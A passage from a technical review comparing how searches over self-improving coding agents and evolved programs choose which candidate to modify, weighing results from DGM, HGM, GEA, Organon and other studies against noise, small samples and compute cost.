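| HGM | Clonal | 77.9% | 46 of 59 |
| MGM without hybridization | Clonal and reaction-norm | 74.6% | 44 of 59 |
| MGM without reaction-norm mutation | Clonal and hybridization | 79.7% | 47 of 59 |
| Full MGM | All three | 93.2% | 55 of 59 |

Adding reaction-norm mutation alone to the HGM's clonal mutation reduced the number of tasks solved by two, and adding hybridization alone increased it by one. The large improvement appeared only with both. The two methods may work well together, for example if reaction-norm mutation produces a useful behavior in one branch and hybridization spreads it to others. But each version was run only once, so a single lucky search by the full MGM could produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many searches they could repeat.

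The model also has to make good use of the additional evidence. Qwen3-Coder-Next is larger than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and specialises in coding, but it does worse on general reasoning tests. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, MGM's lead over HGM shrank to one task. Liu and colleagues suggest that diagnosing why an agent failed requires more general reasoning than writing the code to fix it.

### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing evidence between branches

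*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) took evidence sharing further. Its system, GEA, selects two parents each round and lets each read both parents' records. These records include each parent's past code changes, a failed task, the log of its attempt and the result. Each parent then edits its own code, so the round produces two children.

GEA chooses the two agents with the highest values of

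score × √novelty.

Novelty measures how much an agent's pattern of solved tasks differs from those of the four agents most similar to it. Doubling an agent's novelty raises its value by 41%, so an agent that scores 36% can slightly outrank one that scores 50% if it is twice as novel. Unlike the DGM's random draw, this selection is deterministic, and it rewards agents for solving different tasks rather than for having few children.

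Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM. Each system created 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot. Both started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and later switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of each system's improvement probably came from the change of model.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | DGM | GEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
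| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The Polyglot scores of the two final agents are consistent with 53 and 41 solved tasks out of 60. This 12-task difference is larger than the HGM's lead over the DGM in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it also comes from one search per system.

The SWE-bench comparison is less certain because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks, which would make the 14.3-point gap unreliable. The two best agents from each search were supposed to be tested on all 500 tasks. The lower score, 56.7%, doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 500, but it does match 34 of 60. GEA's 71.0% matches 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60.

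The records of these searches suggest that sharing helps by combining improvements from different branches. Of the nine tool improvements that Weng and colleagues identified as important, GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM's had five. The DGM had discovered the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent. GEA's best agent also had contributions from 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the DGM's.

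An archive can preserve a useful discovery that the best agent lacks. In the DGM and HGM, each child inherits from one parent, so a better rule for choosing that parent still can't combine discoveries from two branches. The search has to make the same discovery again in the other branch, or use information from one branch when modifying agents in another.

### Better edits or better parent choice

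The systems that changed the evidence for editing had the largest leads in these comparisons. On Polyglot, MGM led the HGM by nine tasks and GEA led the DGM by 12, whereas the HGM led the DGM by two. These results favour the view that better edits matter more, but the experiments used different models, budgets and starting agents. A newer model may also benefit more from extra evidence than the models in the HGM's original comparison would have.

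MGM and GEA also changed how parents are chosen, so neither system's lead measures the effect of better edits alone. Isolating that effect would require comparing clonal mutation with MGM's full set of edits under both best-only and lineage-based selection, with hybridization always editing the parent that the selection rule chose. None of these studies ran that experiment. If MGM's edits raised scores by about the same amount under both rules, their benefit would not depend on lineage-based selection. If they raised scores much more under lineage-based selection, their benefit would depend partly on choosing good parents.

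## What the records of search runs show

The log of a search run records every parent, child and test result, so it shows how the search reached its final score. Researchers have used such logs to study whether winning agents descend from weaker ones, and whether the highest-scoring agents have the best descendants.

### The ancestry of the DGM's best agent

Zhang and colleagues traced the best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench run back to the starting agent. The first code change they list made the agent check its patch and retry, up to three attempts in total, if the patch was empty or changed only test files. The next two changes produced the finer file editor described earlier.

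At rounds 4 and 56, an agent on this line scored lower than its parent, yet its descendants later beat every earlier agent. Best-only selection would not have modified either agent, because each had a higher-scoring parent, so a best-only search couldn't have followed exactly this line.

Zhang and colleagues also single out agent 24, which led to many later advances. They describe it as a key innovation, not as a low scorer, so it is weaker evidence for building on weak agents. A best-only search would also build repeatedly on an agent that had the highest score. Any agent that appears in the first third of a run also has plenty of time to accumulate descendants.

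The two dips may not have been real losses. Suppose a line of agents rises from 20% to 50% in eight equal steps, each a true gain of just under 4 points. If the measured gap between parent and child has a standard error of 5 points, as in the earlier example with 60 shared tasks, nearly one step in five will look like a loss. The line would show one or two dips on average, even though every change was an improvement.

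The later dip could also come from the choice of tasks. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, strong agents attempted 140 tasks beyond the usual 60. Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks but none of the other 140. Of those 140, 22 come from the astronomy library Astropy and the rest from Django. If a parent attempted all 200 tasks and its child only 60, they were scored on quite different mixes of projects.

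Even if both dips were real, one successful lineage can't show that best-only selection would have failed. The DGM often modifies agents other than the leader, so its winner will probably have some of them as ancestors whether or not weak agents make good starting points. A best-only search would have used the same rounds on other modifications and might have found a better file editor in another way. It would be more informative to use the log to compare how often modifying the leader eventually led to a new record with how often modifying a weaker agent did.

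A direct test would restore the archive from round 4, continue the search many times under each rule, and compare the results. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) replayed single steps in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. They collected the records of 121 searches in which language models evolved programs for mathematical and competitive programming problems. These programs did not modify themselves. For each of 36 steps that had set a new best score, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The typical replay reached 0.76 of the original score, almost always with a different program.

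Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but their ratio doesn't subtract what the parent had already achieved. If the parent had scored 0.9 of the new record, a replay that reached 0.76 of it would score below the parent. Judging the choice of parent would also require replaying the step from other parents.

Each search ran for 100 rounds, but the median number of modifications between the starting program and the final one was only six in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most branches were dead ends, so an archive that contains one valuable stepping stone will also contain many weak programs that are not worth revisiting.

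### Whether scores predict productive descendants

Wang and colleagues examined whole trees from the finished runs of SICA, the DGM and the HGM, rather than just the winning lines, which include only agents whose descendants succeeded. For each agent they calculated an observed clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the highest pass rate among its descendants. They left out the agent's own pass rate because SICA and the DGM use it as the prediction.

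They then measured how well each system's guide to choosing parents correlated with the observed CMP. For SICA and the DGM, they used the agent's own score as the guide. For the HGM, they used the pooled pass rate of the clade. This rate has an unfair advantage, because the clade contains the best descendant, whose results would help to predict themselves. To limit this leakage, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant. The prediction is then

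passes in the remaining branches / evaluations in the remaining branches.

For example, in the six-agent tree used earlier to compare the selection rules, R is the parent of B and C, B is the parent of B1 and B2, and C is the parent of C1.

| Agent | Own score | Observed CMP | Prediction from the remaining branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.20 | 0.50, from B | 17 of 40 = 0.425, from C and C1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30, from B1 | 5 of 20 = 0.25, from B2 |
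| C | 0.40 | 0.45, from C1 | None |

C has only one child, so removing that child's branch leaves it with no descendants. The HGM's correlation can therefore cover only agents with at least two children, while the correlations for SICA and the DGM can cover every agent with a descendant.

Wang and colleagues report each correlation in two forms. The weighted form gives an agent more influence when its prediction is based on more evaluations, and the unweighted form counts all agents equally.

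| Benchmark and form | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Verified-60, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

All the correlations are positive, so agents with higher scores tended to have better descendants. Wang and colleagues consider the link weak for individual scores and much stronger for pooled ones. However, removing the weighting reduces the HGM's lead over SICA on SWE-Verified-60 from 0.334 to 0.068, while increasing it on Polyglot. Weighting favours agents near the root, whose clades contain the most evaluations and overlap with one another, so a few large clades may account for much of the weighted result.

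On each benchmark, the three systems' figures also come from different trees, since each system was measured on the agents it created. A difference between systems could therefore reflect the agents, the number of tests or the shape of the tree, rather than the quality of the guide. A fairer comparison would test how well the individual score and the pooled rate each predict the success of the same agents' descendants in a single tree.

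The trees were also small. SICA's run on SWE-Verified-60 broke down after about six agents, at most five of which had descendants. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.444 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.95. HGM's tree could hold about 56 agents, of which at most 27 could have two or more children. Even with 27 independent points, the interval for a correlation of 0.512 would run from about 0.16 to 0.75. The true uncertainty is greater because the agents aren't independent. For example, every ancestor of the tree's best agent has the same observed CMP.

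The observed CMP is unreliable when descendants have had few tests, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If every agent in a tree has a 50% chance of passing each task and attempts ten tasks, the best of two descendants will score 59% on average and the best of ten will score 74%, so the larger clade will look more productive even though its agents are no better.

In the HGM's runs, easy tasks also tended to finish first, which inflated the scores of agents with few results. This alone could give a clade with many such agents both a high pooled rate and a high observed CMP. Removing the best descendant's branch doesn't correct this bias.

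### Better ancestors or noisy scores

Wang and colleagues call the weak link between an agent's score and its descendants' performance the "Metaproductivity–Performance Mismatch". One explanation is that some agents produce better descendants than their scores suggest. Such an agent might be unusually good at editing code, or its scaffold might be easy to improve. Lineage-based selection would then detect a potential for improvement that no test of the agent's own coding ability could reveal.

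The other explanation is that pooling reduces noise, because a clade's rate is based on more results than one agent's score. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so their results also give some indication of the parent's true pass rate. Pooling could therefore predict better even if every agent were equally good at producing improvements. Wang and colleagues list this steadier estimate among the benefits of pooling.

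Repeated tests indicate how much noise to expect in an agent's score. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues ran twenty agents eight times each on benchmarks of about 90 tasks. An agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs, which corresponds to roughly 4 points on a benchmark of 60 tasks.

Suppose a parent's true pass rate completely determines that of its best descendant, and both vary between agents with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 4 points of noise affect each measured score, the expected correlation is

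5² / (5² + 4²) = 0.61.

If the true rates vary by only 3 points, the expected correlation falls to 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36, in the middle of the 0.27 to 0.44 range reported for SICA and the DGM. Noise alone could therefore produce correlations this low if the agents were fairly similar, but not if they differed by much more, and the true spread is unknown.

If the mismatch is mostly noise, a best-only search could remove much of it by testing its leading candidates more, although pooling might still need fewer new tests because it reuses existing results. If some agents really are better ancestors, more tests of those agents would not identify them, and the search would have to look at their descendants.

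Retesting parents on many more tasks could help distinguish between the explanations. Experimenters could choose agents whose own scores and clade rates disagree, and run each on about 600 new tasks, which would reduce the standard error to 2 points. They would then have each agent produce the same number of new children and test those children on other tasks. If the parents' more accurate scores predicted the children's scores as well as the old clade rates did, noise would be the better explanation. If the clade rates still added information, some agents would have an advantage as ancestors that their own scores don't measure.

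*Beneath the Surface* tested parent choice on four pools, each holding four agents with three children apiece. Wang and colleagues ran parents and children eight times on tasks kept out of the search, and calculated how often existing selection rules would pick the agent whose children gained most. On banking tasks the rules did so 17.5% and 8.8% of the time in the two pools, worse than the 25% expected from random choice. On coding tasks they did so 59.5% and 55.7% of the time. Scores were therefore a useful guide to choosing parents for coding tasks, which the DGM and the HGM were built for, though each kind of task had only two pools.

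The measure of gain is biased against high-scoring parents because it subtracts the parent's score from the children's average. A parent that scores 3 points too high through luck appears to produce 3 points less improvement. The eight repetitions reduce this problem, but comparing the children's final scores would avoid it. One common process, rather than the agents themselves, made all the edits, so the experiment measures how easy the agents' scaffolds were to improve, not how well the agents edit.

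A test of editing skill has to give different agents the same code to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls this a same-start comparison and describes one from AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites an inner one. The AIDE² researchers gave the same starting point to an agent discovered by the system and to one designed by people, and ran each three times as the outer agent. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which they considered inconclusive. The same kind of test on agents from the HGM's tree could show whether agents with productive clades are better editors.

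### Plateaus in Organon's logs

Some systems can change their selection rule during a run, and their logs record what happens after the change. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs and can rewrite most of its own search procedure during a run. They ran it once on each of 21 tasks, with up to 100 attempts per task.

On AHC027, a contest problem about planning a recurring cleaning route, Organon first changed its selection rule to favour the leading program more, raising that program's chance of selection from about 27% to 58%. Six of the next eight attempts modified the leader, and all six made it worse. Organon then multiplied each program's weight by 0.3 for every time it had been chosen in the last four selections. The next batch of attempts set a new record after 20 attempts without one. The final program's ancestors include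 three that scored worse than their own parents.

This sequence fits the idea that best-only selection can get stuck, but the timing doesn't prove that the new rule ended the plateau. If every attempt had a 5% chance of setting a record, a search would have a 36% chance of going 20 attempts without one, and a 34% chance of setting at least one in the next eight, even with no change of rule. Organon also revised itself at least once directly before 80% of batches, excluding the first in each run, so almost any success would closely follow a revision. The attempt that ended the AHC027 plateau combined code from two branches, which may have mattered more than the choice of parent. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that progress after a revision does not show what caused the progress.

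Three other plateaus ended after changes that had nothing to do with choosing parents:

- In a problem about placing points in a triangle, a 35-attempt plateau ended after Organon matched each new program's computing time to its parent's.
- In a problem about autocorrelation, a 41-attempt plateau ended after it showed the editing model the code of other strong programs.
- In circle packing, a 17-attempt plateau ended after it stored the best arrangement of circles as data, so that later programs no longer had to find it again.

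Organon's logs also include examples of noisy scores misleading the search. In a contest problem where lower costs are better, one program had a recorded cost of 1.16 million, but when Organon ran it again, the cost was between 1.64 and 1.71 million. A best-only search could have kept building on that program because of one lucky result. Organon responded by testing programs repeatedly and ranking them by average score.

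Some of Organon's revisions favoured the best program more strongly. On LayerNorm, a task to speed up code for graphics processors, Organon had given extra weight to programs that differed from the best one. After detecting that only the best program's line was still improving, it dropped this bonus and multiplied that program's weight by 2.5.

On ConvDiv, another task of this kind, Organon tried a simple form of lineage-based selection that ranked a program partly by its best child's score. The rule ranked a program with a 1.13-fold speedup above one with a 2.85-fold speedup, and led to the two worst results in the batch. Organon then reduced the lineage term to 5% of the weight. One batch is little evidence against lineage-based selection in general, and HGM's rule differs because it pools the results of all descendants instead of using only the best child's.

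## Repeated trials in other program searches

Organon ran once on each task, and most searches over self-modifying agents have also run only once per version, because testing is expensive. Other program searches also involve choosing a parent, but their tests are much cheaper. For example, a language model might edit a program that solves a geometry problem, and a quick calculation scores the result. Researchers can therefore repeat each search many times and see how much of a difference in results is due to luck.

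### Thirty search methods on three problems

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 search methods using more than 3.1 million model outputs. They used three mathematical problems:

- Circle packing: fit 26 circles into a square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible.
- The Heilbronn triangle problem: place points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.
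- The second autocorrelation inequality: find a non-negative function whose convolution with itself is as flat as possible.

The experiments ran four models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on each of three problems, for 12 model-problem pairs. Within each pair, every method had the same number of model outputs per run: 1,600 for the two small Qwen models, 320 for GPT-OSS-20B and 160 for GPT-OSS-120B.

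The baseline was best-only selection. At each step the model wrote 4 to 16 new versions of the best program so far, and the best of all the programs became the next parent. Gupta and colleagues ran this baseline 100 times on each Qwen pair and 30 times on each GPT-OSS pair. They ran each alternative five times.

One group of alternatives picked the parent at random from an elite archive of the 10, 20 or 30 highest-scoring programs. Another group built on the best program most of the time and otherwise picked uniformly at random from all earlier programs, regardless of score.

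#### Scoring a program by its subtree

A third group borrowed from tree search, the technique that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further. One version, UCT, modifies the program with the highest value of

Q(x) + c × √( log(N_parent + 1) / (N_x + 1) ),

where Q(x) is the best score found anywhere in the subtree of program x, including x itself. N_x is the number of times the search has modified x, N_parent is the same count for its parent, and c sets the strength of the bonus for neglected programs. A program that scores 0.60 but has a descendant at 0.90 therefore gets a Q of 0.90.

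A second version, PUCT, replaces the bonus with

c × P(x) × √(1 + t) / (1 + N_x),

where t is the number of steps so far and P(x) depends on how x's own score ranks. With four programs, P is 0.4 for the best and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. PUCT therefore explores neglected programs too, but prefers those that already score well.

Of the rules in the experiment, these are the most similar to lineage-based selection. The main difference is that HGM pools every pass and failure in a clade, while UCT and PUCT use only the best result. Under UCT and PUCT, all ancestors of the best-scoring program therefore have the same Q as that program, and their selection scores differ only in the bonus.

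#### Results

The table compares several rules with best-only selection, using the averages Gupta and colleagues published for the three smaller models. It covers nine pairs and puts scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the search picks a parent | Average change from best-only | Pairs with a higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 10 | +0.9 | 6 of 9 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | −0.4 | 4 of 9 |
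| Best program 80% of the time, any program 20% | +2.9 | 6 of 9 |
| Best program 70% of the time, any program 30% | −0.5 | 5 of 9 |
| Any program, always at random | −5.4 | 1 of 9 |
| UCT with c = 0.1 | +0.2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCT with c = 1 | +0.7 | 4 of 9 |
| UCT with c = 10 | −0.5 | 2 of 9 |

The published p-values suggest that each of these average changes has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Only purely random choice, which ignores scores, differs from best-only selection by much more than that, and it is clearly worse. *Hyperagents*, by contrast, found no clear difference between random choice and its handcrafted formula with five runs of each.

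The 80/20 rule ranked first among the 30 methods. In 91.4% of resampled comparisons, its best result from five runs beat the best result from five best-only runs on at least seven of the 12 pairs. Its p-value was 0.023, but even if none of the 30 methods were better than the baseline, about 0.7 of them on average would reach a p-value that low by chance. Holm's correction for the number of tests raises the p-value to 0.678.

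The details also suggest luck. Most of the rule's gain came from the Heilbronn problem, where Qwen3-4B averaged 32 with best-only selection, 36 with the 80/20 rule and 19 with the 70/30 rule. Such a small change in the rule is unlikely to have so large an effect, and with only five runs on such a variable problem, the difference could easily be chance.

Larger elite archives brought no significant gain in the main analysis, though an appendix lists one exception. With GPT-OSS-120B on the Heilbronn problem, choosing from the top 10 has a p-value below 0.00001. This is misleading because the test draws its comparison scores from 30 best-only runs, so any method that beats the best of those 30 gets the lowest possible p-value. If two methods were equally good, the best of five new runs would still beat the best of 30 old ones with probability 5/35, or about 14%. The same problem affects other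 very low p-values for the GPT-OSS models, but not the comparison across all 12 pairs, which shuffles the scores of both methods together.

At all three settings, UCT's average was within a point of best-only selection's, a difference that could be due to chance. The best setting varied from pair to pair. In circle packing with Qwen3-4B, c = 10 raised the average from 85 to 91, while the other two settings lowered it to about 81. Tree search might help someone who knew the right setting in advance, but finding that setting would use part of the budget.

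#### Why OpenEvolve came last

OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. It keeps an elite archive, occasionally picks parents at random, writes one new program at a time, shows the model extra programs as inspiration, and can run separate populations, called islands, that exchange their best members. The full combination ranked last of the 30 methods. Its best of five beat the baseline's on a majority of pairs only 3.3% of the time.

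Its way of choosing parents was probably not the main reason. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version that chose parents the same way and wrote one program at a time, but had no inspiration programs or islands. Adding the inspiration programs lowered the average score in eight of the nine pairs with both results. For GPT-OSS-20B on the Heilbronn problem, the average fell from 92 to 65. Showing the editing model more evidence helped in *Mendel Gödel Machine* and *Group-Evolving Agents*, but those systems used stronger models and gave them records of what had worked and failed, not just more code.

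OpenEvolve with one island was the worst recipe overall, but it sometimes did well. With Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, it averaged 59, against 32 for best-only selection. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the search method for each model and problem.

### Dropping weak searches early

It is hard to know in advance which method will suit a problem, so Gupta and colleagues also tried starting many searches and stopping the weak ones. Their best schedule started 12 searches with different methods and ran each for a quarter of its normal length. It kept the five with the highest scores until the halfway point, two until three quarters, and one to the end. The total cost is

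(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 5 full runs.

They compared this schedule with other ways of spending the same budget, using 100,000 simulated trials that drew on the stored runs.

| How the search spends five runs' worth of budget | Average best score |
|---|---|
| One method picked at random, run five times | 82.49% |
| Best-only selection, run five times | 84.35% |
| Five methods, run once each | 84.54% |
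| Twelve methods, reduced to five, two and one | 85.75% |

The schedule works because early scores help predict final ones. Halfway through the run, the rank correlation between current and final score was above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 pairs. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a search keeps its best program, so its final score can't be lower than its halfway score. After a tenth of the run, the correlations ranged from 0 to 0.47.

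The Heilbronn problem again produced most of the improvement. The average lead over best-only selection was 1.4 points, or 16.8 points summed over the 12 pairs, and 10.6 of those came from the smallest model on that problem. The published standard error of 0.02 covers only the randomness of the simulation, not the much larger uncertainty from having only five real runs of each alternative method.

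Stopping weak runs may matter more than having many different methods. When Gupta and colleagues drew all the searches from variants of PUCT, their best schedule still averaged 85.65%. A designer of self-modifying agents could similarly start several independent best-only searches from the original agent and stop the weak ones. This would protect against one bad early lineage without spending rounds on weak agents inside a search.

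Early stopping can also discard a search that would have recovered. For Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, starting 17 searches and continuing only the leader after a quarter of the run gave an average of 45.5%. Running five methods to the end gave 51.1%, and five best-only runs gave 56.1%.

### When greedy search stalls

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested search strategies on 18 tasks that are closer to software engineering than mathematical puzzles are. In each task, an agent tries to improve published machine learning code, for example by making a classifier fairer, defending it against poisoned training data or getting it to learn from few labelled examples. Six agents attempted every task three times, with 100 steps per attempt, for 324 runs in total. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, but they differed in their prompts and memory as well as in how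 they chose what to modify.

The simplest agent was Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch. It keeps a change only if the score strictly improves on validation data, which is reserved for use during the search. This is best-only selection with one child at a time. The table gives each agent's average improvement on separate test data, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible results. Three tasks have no worst possible result, so their range begins at the starting score.

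| Agent | Choice of program to modify | All 18 tasks | Nine "dense" tasks | Nine "sparse" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Best program, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best program in the current stage | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Best program | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Best program, with some repairs of broken ones | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
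| OpenEvolve | Mostly an elite archive, sometimes random | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains, one for each idea | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | UCT tree search | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Zou and colleagues stress that a simple greedy agent nearly matched The AI Scientist v2, a complex tree search. But the tree search also chooses parents greedily, always expanding the highest-scoring program within each of its four stages. AIDE spends most of its steps on the best program too, so the three strongest of the six original agents all relied mainly on best-only selection.

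AIRA is closer to the HGM than the UCT searches on the mathematical problems are, because it scores a program by the average result in its subtree rather than the best. It had the lowest win rate against the other methods, at 28.4% when AdaptiveSearch was included. This is some evidence against lineage-based selection, but AIRA also expands several children at once and uses its own prompts, so the way it chooses parents may not explain its low win rate.

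#### Tasks with many or few improvements

Zou and colleagues measured how much improvement the agents found per unit of distance from the original code, then split the tasks at the median into "dense" ones, where useful changes are common, and "sparse" ones, where they are rare. Autoresearch ranked first of seven on the dense tasks and sixth on the sparse ones.

This fits the argument for stepping stones, since an agent that accepts only improvements gets stuck when few single changes help. But the split between sparse and dense tasks is based on the agents' own results, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, and the comparison is sensitive to where the line falls. The tasks nearest the line are ColoredMNIST on the sparse side and Opacus on the dense side. Autoresearch did much worse than most agents on ColoredMNIST and was the only one to make a sizeable gain on Opacus. If these two tasks swapped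 groups, Autoresearch would average 0.033 on the sparse tasks, against 0.040 for The AI Scientist v2, and would rank third of the six original agents.

The logs contain little evidence that diversity is worth pursuing for its own sake. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was almost uncorrelated with its final result (0.01). OpenEvolve tried the most kinds relative to its number of working attempts but stayed closest to the original code. Autoresearch, which never kept a change that lowered its score, moved more than twice as far from the original code as OpenEvolve did.

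#### Switching strategies

Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to combine the two approaches. It starts as Autoresearch. If the best validation score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it creates up to three branches from the best programs found so far and takes one step in each in turn. Each branch's first idea must use a different mechanism from those in the other branches, so changing only the learning rate doesn't count.

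Each branch in AdaptiveSearch is greedy and keeps only changes that improve its own best score, so the search never builds on a change that has just made a program worse. AdaptiveSearch follows several lines of programs instead of one, but it stays closer to best-only selection than archive sampling does.

AdaptiveSearch's average of 0.208 was the highest of the seven agents, and all of its gain over Autoresearch came from the sparse tasks. But Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing the other agents' results on the same 18 tasks, and one of its thresholds uses distances measured in those runs. After the switch, AdaptiveSearch also gives the model new guidance on what kind of change to try. Testing it on new tasks, and against a version with the guidance but no branches, would show how much the branching contributes.

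The switch is attractive for self-modifying agents because the search explores only after it has stalled, when it has less to lose. However, the 50-step window would need to be much shorter, since the DGM's whole run had only 80 rounds.

### Searches that barely select at all

If the choice of parent matters a great deal, a search that makes no such choice should do badly. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two such searches. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in generations, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

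Two baselines, independent sampling and the generational method, were compared with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with many more components, on nine mathematical problems at $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the generational method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a rerun could easily change either count by one or two. The baselines also used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, while ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper models from the same family.

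This seems to conflict with the results of Gupta and colleagues, who found that choosing parents at random worked poorly on the three problems they studied. One possible reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than the small models in that experiment. A model that can write a good program from scratch depends less on being given a good one to edit.

The way researchers set up a problem could matter more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower is better, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Prompts also mattered, since ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three without them.

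One of their experiments is especially relevant to agents because it searched for scaffolds to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches scored each scaffold by running it three times over a set of questions. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times, their scores on those questions fell, which suggests that the winners had been selected partly because they scored well by chance. On new questions, every winner did worse than a simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The results of ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable. When scores are this noisy, better testing may help more than a better rule for choosing parents.

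### Learning a rule from recorded searches

A system can learn a rule from its own past searches instead of having one chosen by hand. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replaying recorded trees, which contain the programs from each search and their scores. To test a new rule, the system starts at the root and uses the rule to choose which branch to reveal next. The outcomes are already recorded, so no model has to write new programs and no evaluator has to run them. A single compute-intensive search can therefore be reused for many tests that take little compute.

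The rule is a short program that controls which branches to continue, when to open a new one from the root, how many to run in parallel and when to stop. A language model reads the replays and rewrites the rule several times. The system picks the version that reaches high scores with the fewest model calls, uses it for the next real search, and adds the resulting tree to its records.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with keeping the original handwritten rule on four tasks that involve speeding up GPU code. On two of them, the learned rules reached about the same performance with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On the other two, their code ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast after a similar number of attempts. These gains are much larger than any difference between fixed rules on the mathematical problems, but they come from only four tasks and include the effects of parallel running and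 early stopping.

*Dream-RSI* also includes a search over agent scaffolds, which raised the starting scaffold's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, by more than eight points. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat this search with a fixed rule because doing so would have cost over $100,000, so it is unclear whether the learned rule contributed to the gain.

Replay cannot show whether a weak program that the original search abandoned would have been a stepping stone to a better one. The record has no descendants for that program, so a rule that returns to it gains nothing in the replay. Rules that choose much as past searches did will therefore tend to look better than rules that would have explored what those searches neglected.

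### What these searches leave out

In the searches described here, the same language model with the same instructions edits every program in the tree. The programs only perform their own task, such as packing circles, so better code doesn't make a lineage better at improving itself. In the DGM and the HGM, by contrast, a child that gains a better editing tool uses that tool to write its own children.

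This difference is especially important for lineage-based selection, which is appealing partly because descendants' results may reveal which agents are good at modifying themselves. Circle-packing programs can't modify themselves. Pooling descendants' results can also reduce noise, but the score of a circle packing is exact. The weak results for UCT on the mathematical problems are therefore little evidence of how well HGM's rule works for agents.

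Exact scores also help best-only selection, because a bad program can't rank first by luck. The AIME experiment is better evidence of what happens when scores are noisy.

The results are more direct evidence on whether weak programs can be stepping stones to better code. Each search run with the Qwen models produced 1,600 programs, 20 times as many as the DGM's 80 agents, so weak programs had far more time to lead to better ones. Even so, occasionally building on them improved the average result slightly at best.

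An archive could still be more valuable when agents edit themselves, since a low-scoring agent might be a good editor. Testing this would require running both best-only selection and archive sampling with a fixed editor and with self-improving ones. The DGM paper reports all four combinations except best-only selection with a fixed editor, and without that one we can't tell whether the archive's advantage depends on self-modification.

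## Gains per unit of compute

Ranking searches by the performance of their final agents favours those that used the most compute. Dividing each gain by the compute used corrects for this, but the ranking then depends on how compute is measured. In one comparison, archive sampling gained more per evaluation than best-only selection but less per hour of processor time.

### Points per dollar

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full DGM's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and that the latest-only and fixed-editor runs cost about $10,000 each. They give no cost for the best-only run, so the table shows its rate at both prices.

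| Version | Gain in points | Cost | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 30.0 | $22,000 | 1.4 |
| Fixed editor | 19.0 | $10,000 | 1.9 |
| Latest-only | 3.0 | $10,000 | 0.3 |
| Best-only | 19.7 | Not given | 0.9 at $22,000, 2.0 at $10,000 |

Of the three versions with known costs, the fixed-editor version gained the most per dollar. It draws parents from an archive, like the full DGM, so its result doesn't show which way of choosing a parent is better. Comparing archive sampling with best-only selection on gain per dollar requires the cost of the best-only run, which is missing. Best-only selection would match the full DGM's rate if its run cost about $14,400, and would beat it at any lower cost.

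Most of the money went to testing, so the number of agents tested gives a rough estimate of what the best-only run cost. Sixty SWE-bench evaluations cost about $350, or nearly $6 each. About 41 of the full DGM's children could edit code, and testing each of them on 60 tasks would cost about $14,000, nearly two thirds of the total. Each agent that went on to 200 tasks cost about $800 more. In the two cheaper runs, only about 26 children could edit code, so the same 60-task tests would cost about $9,000.

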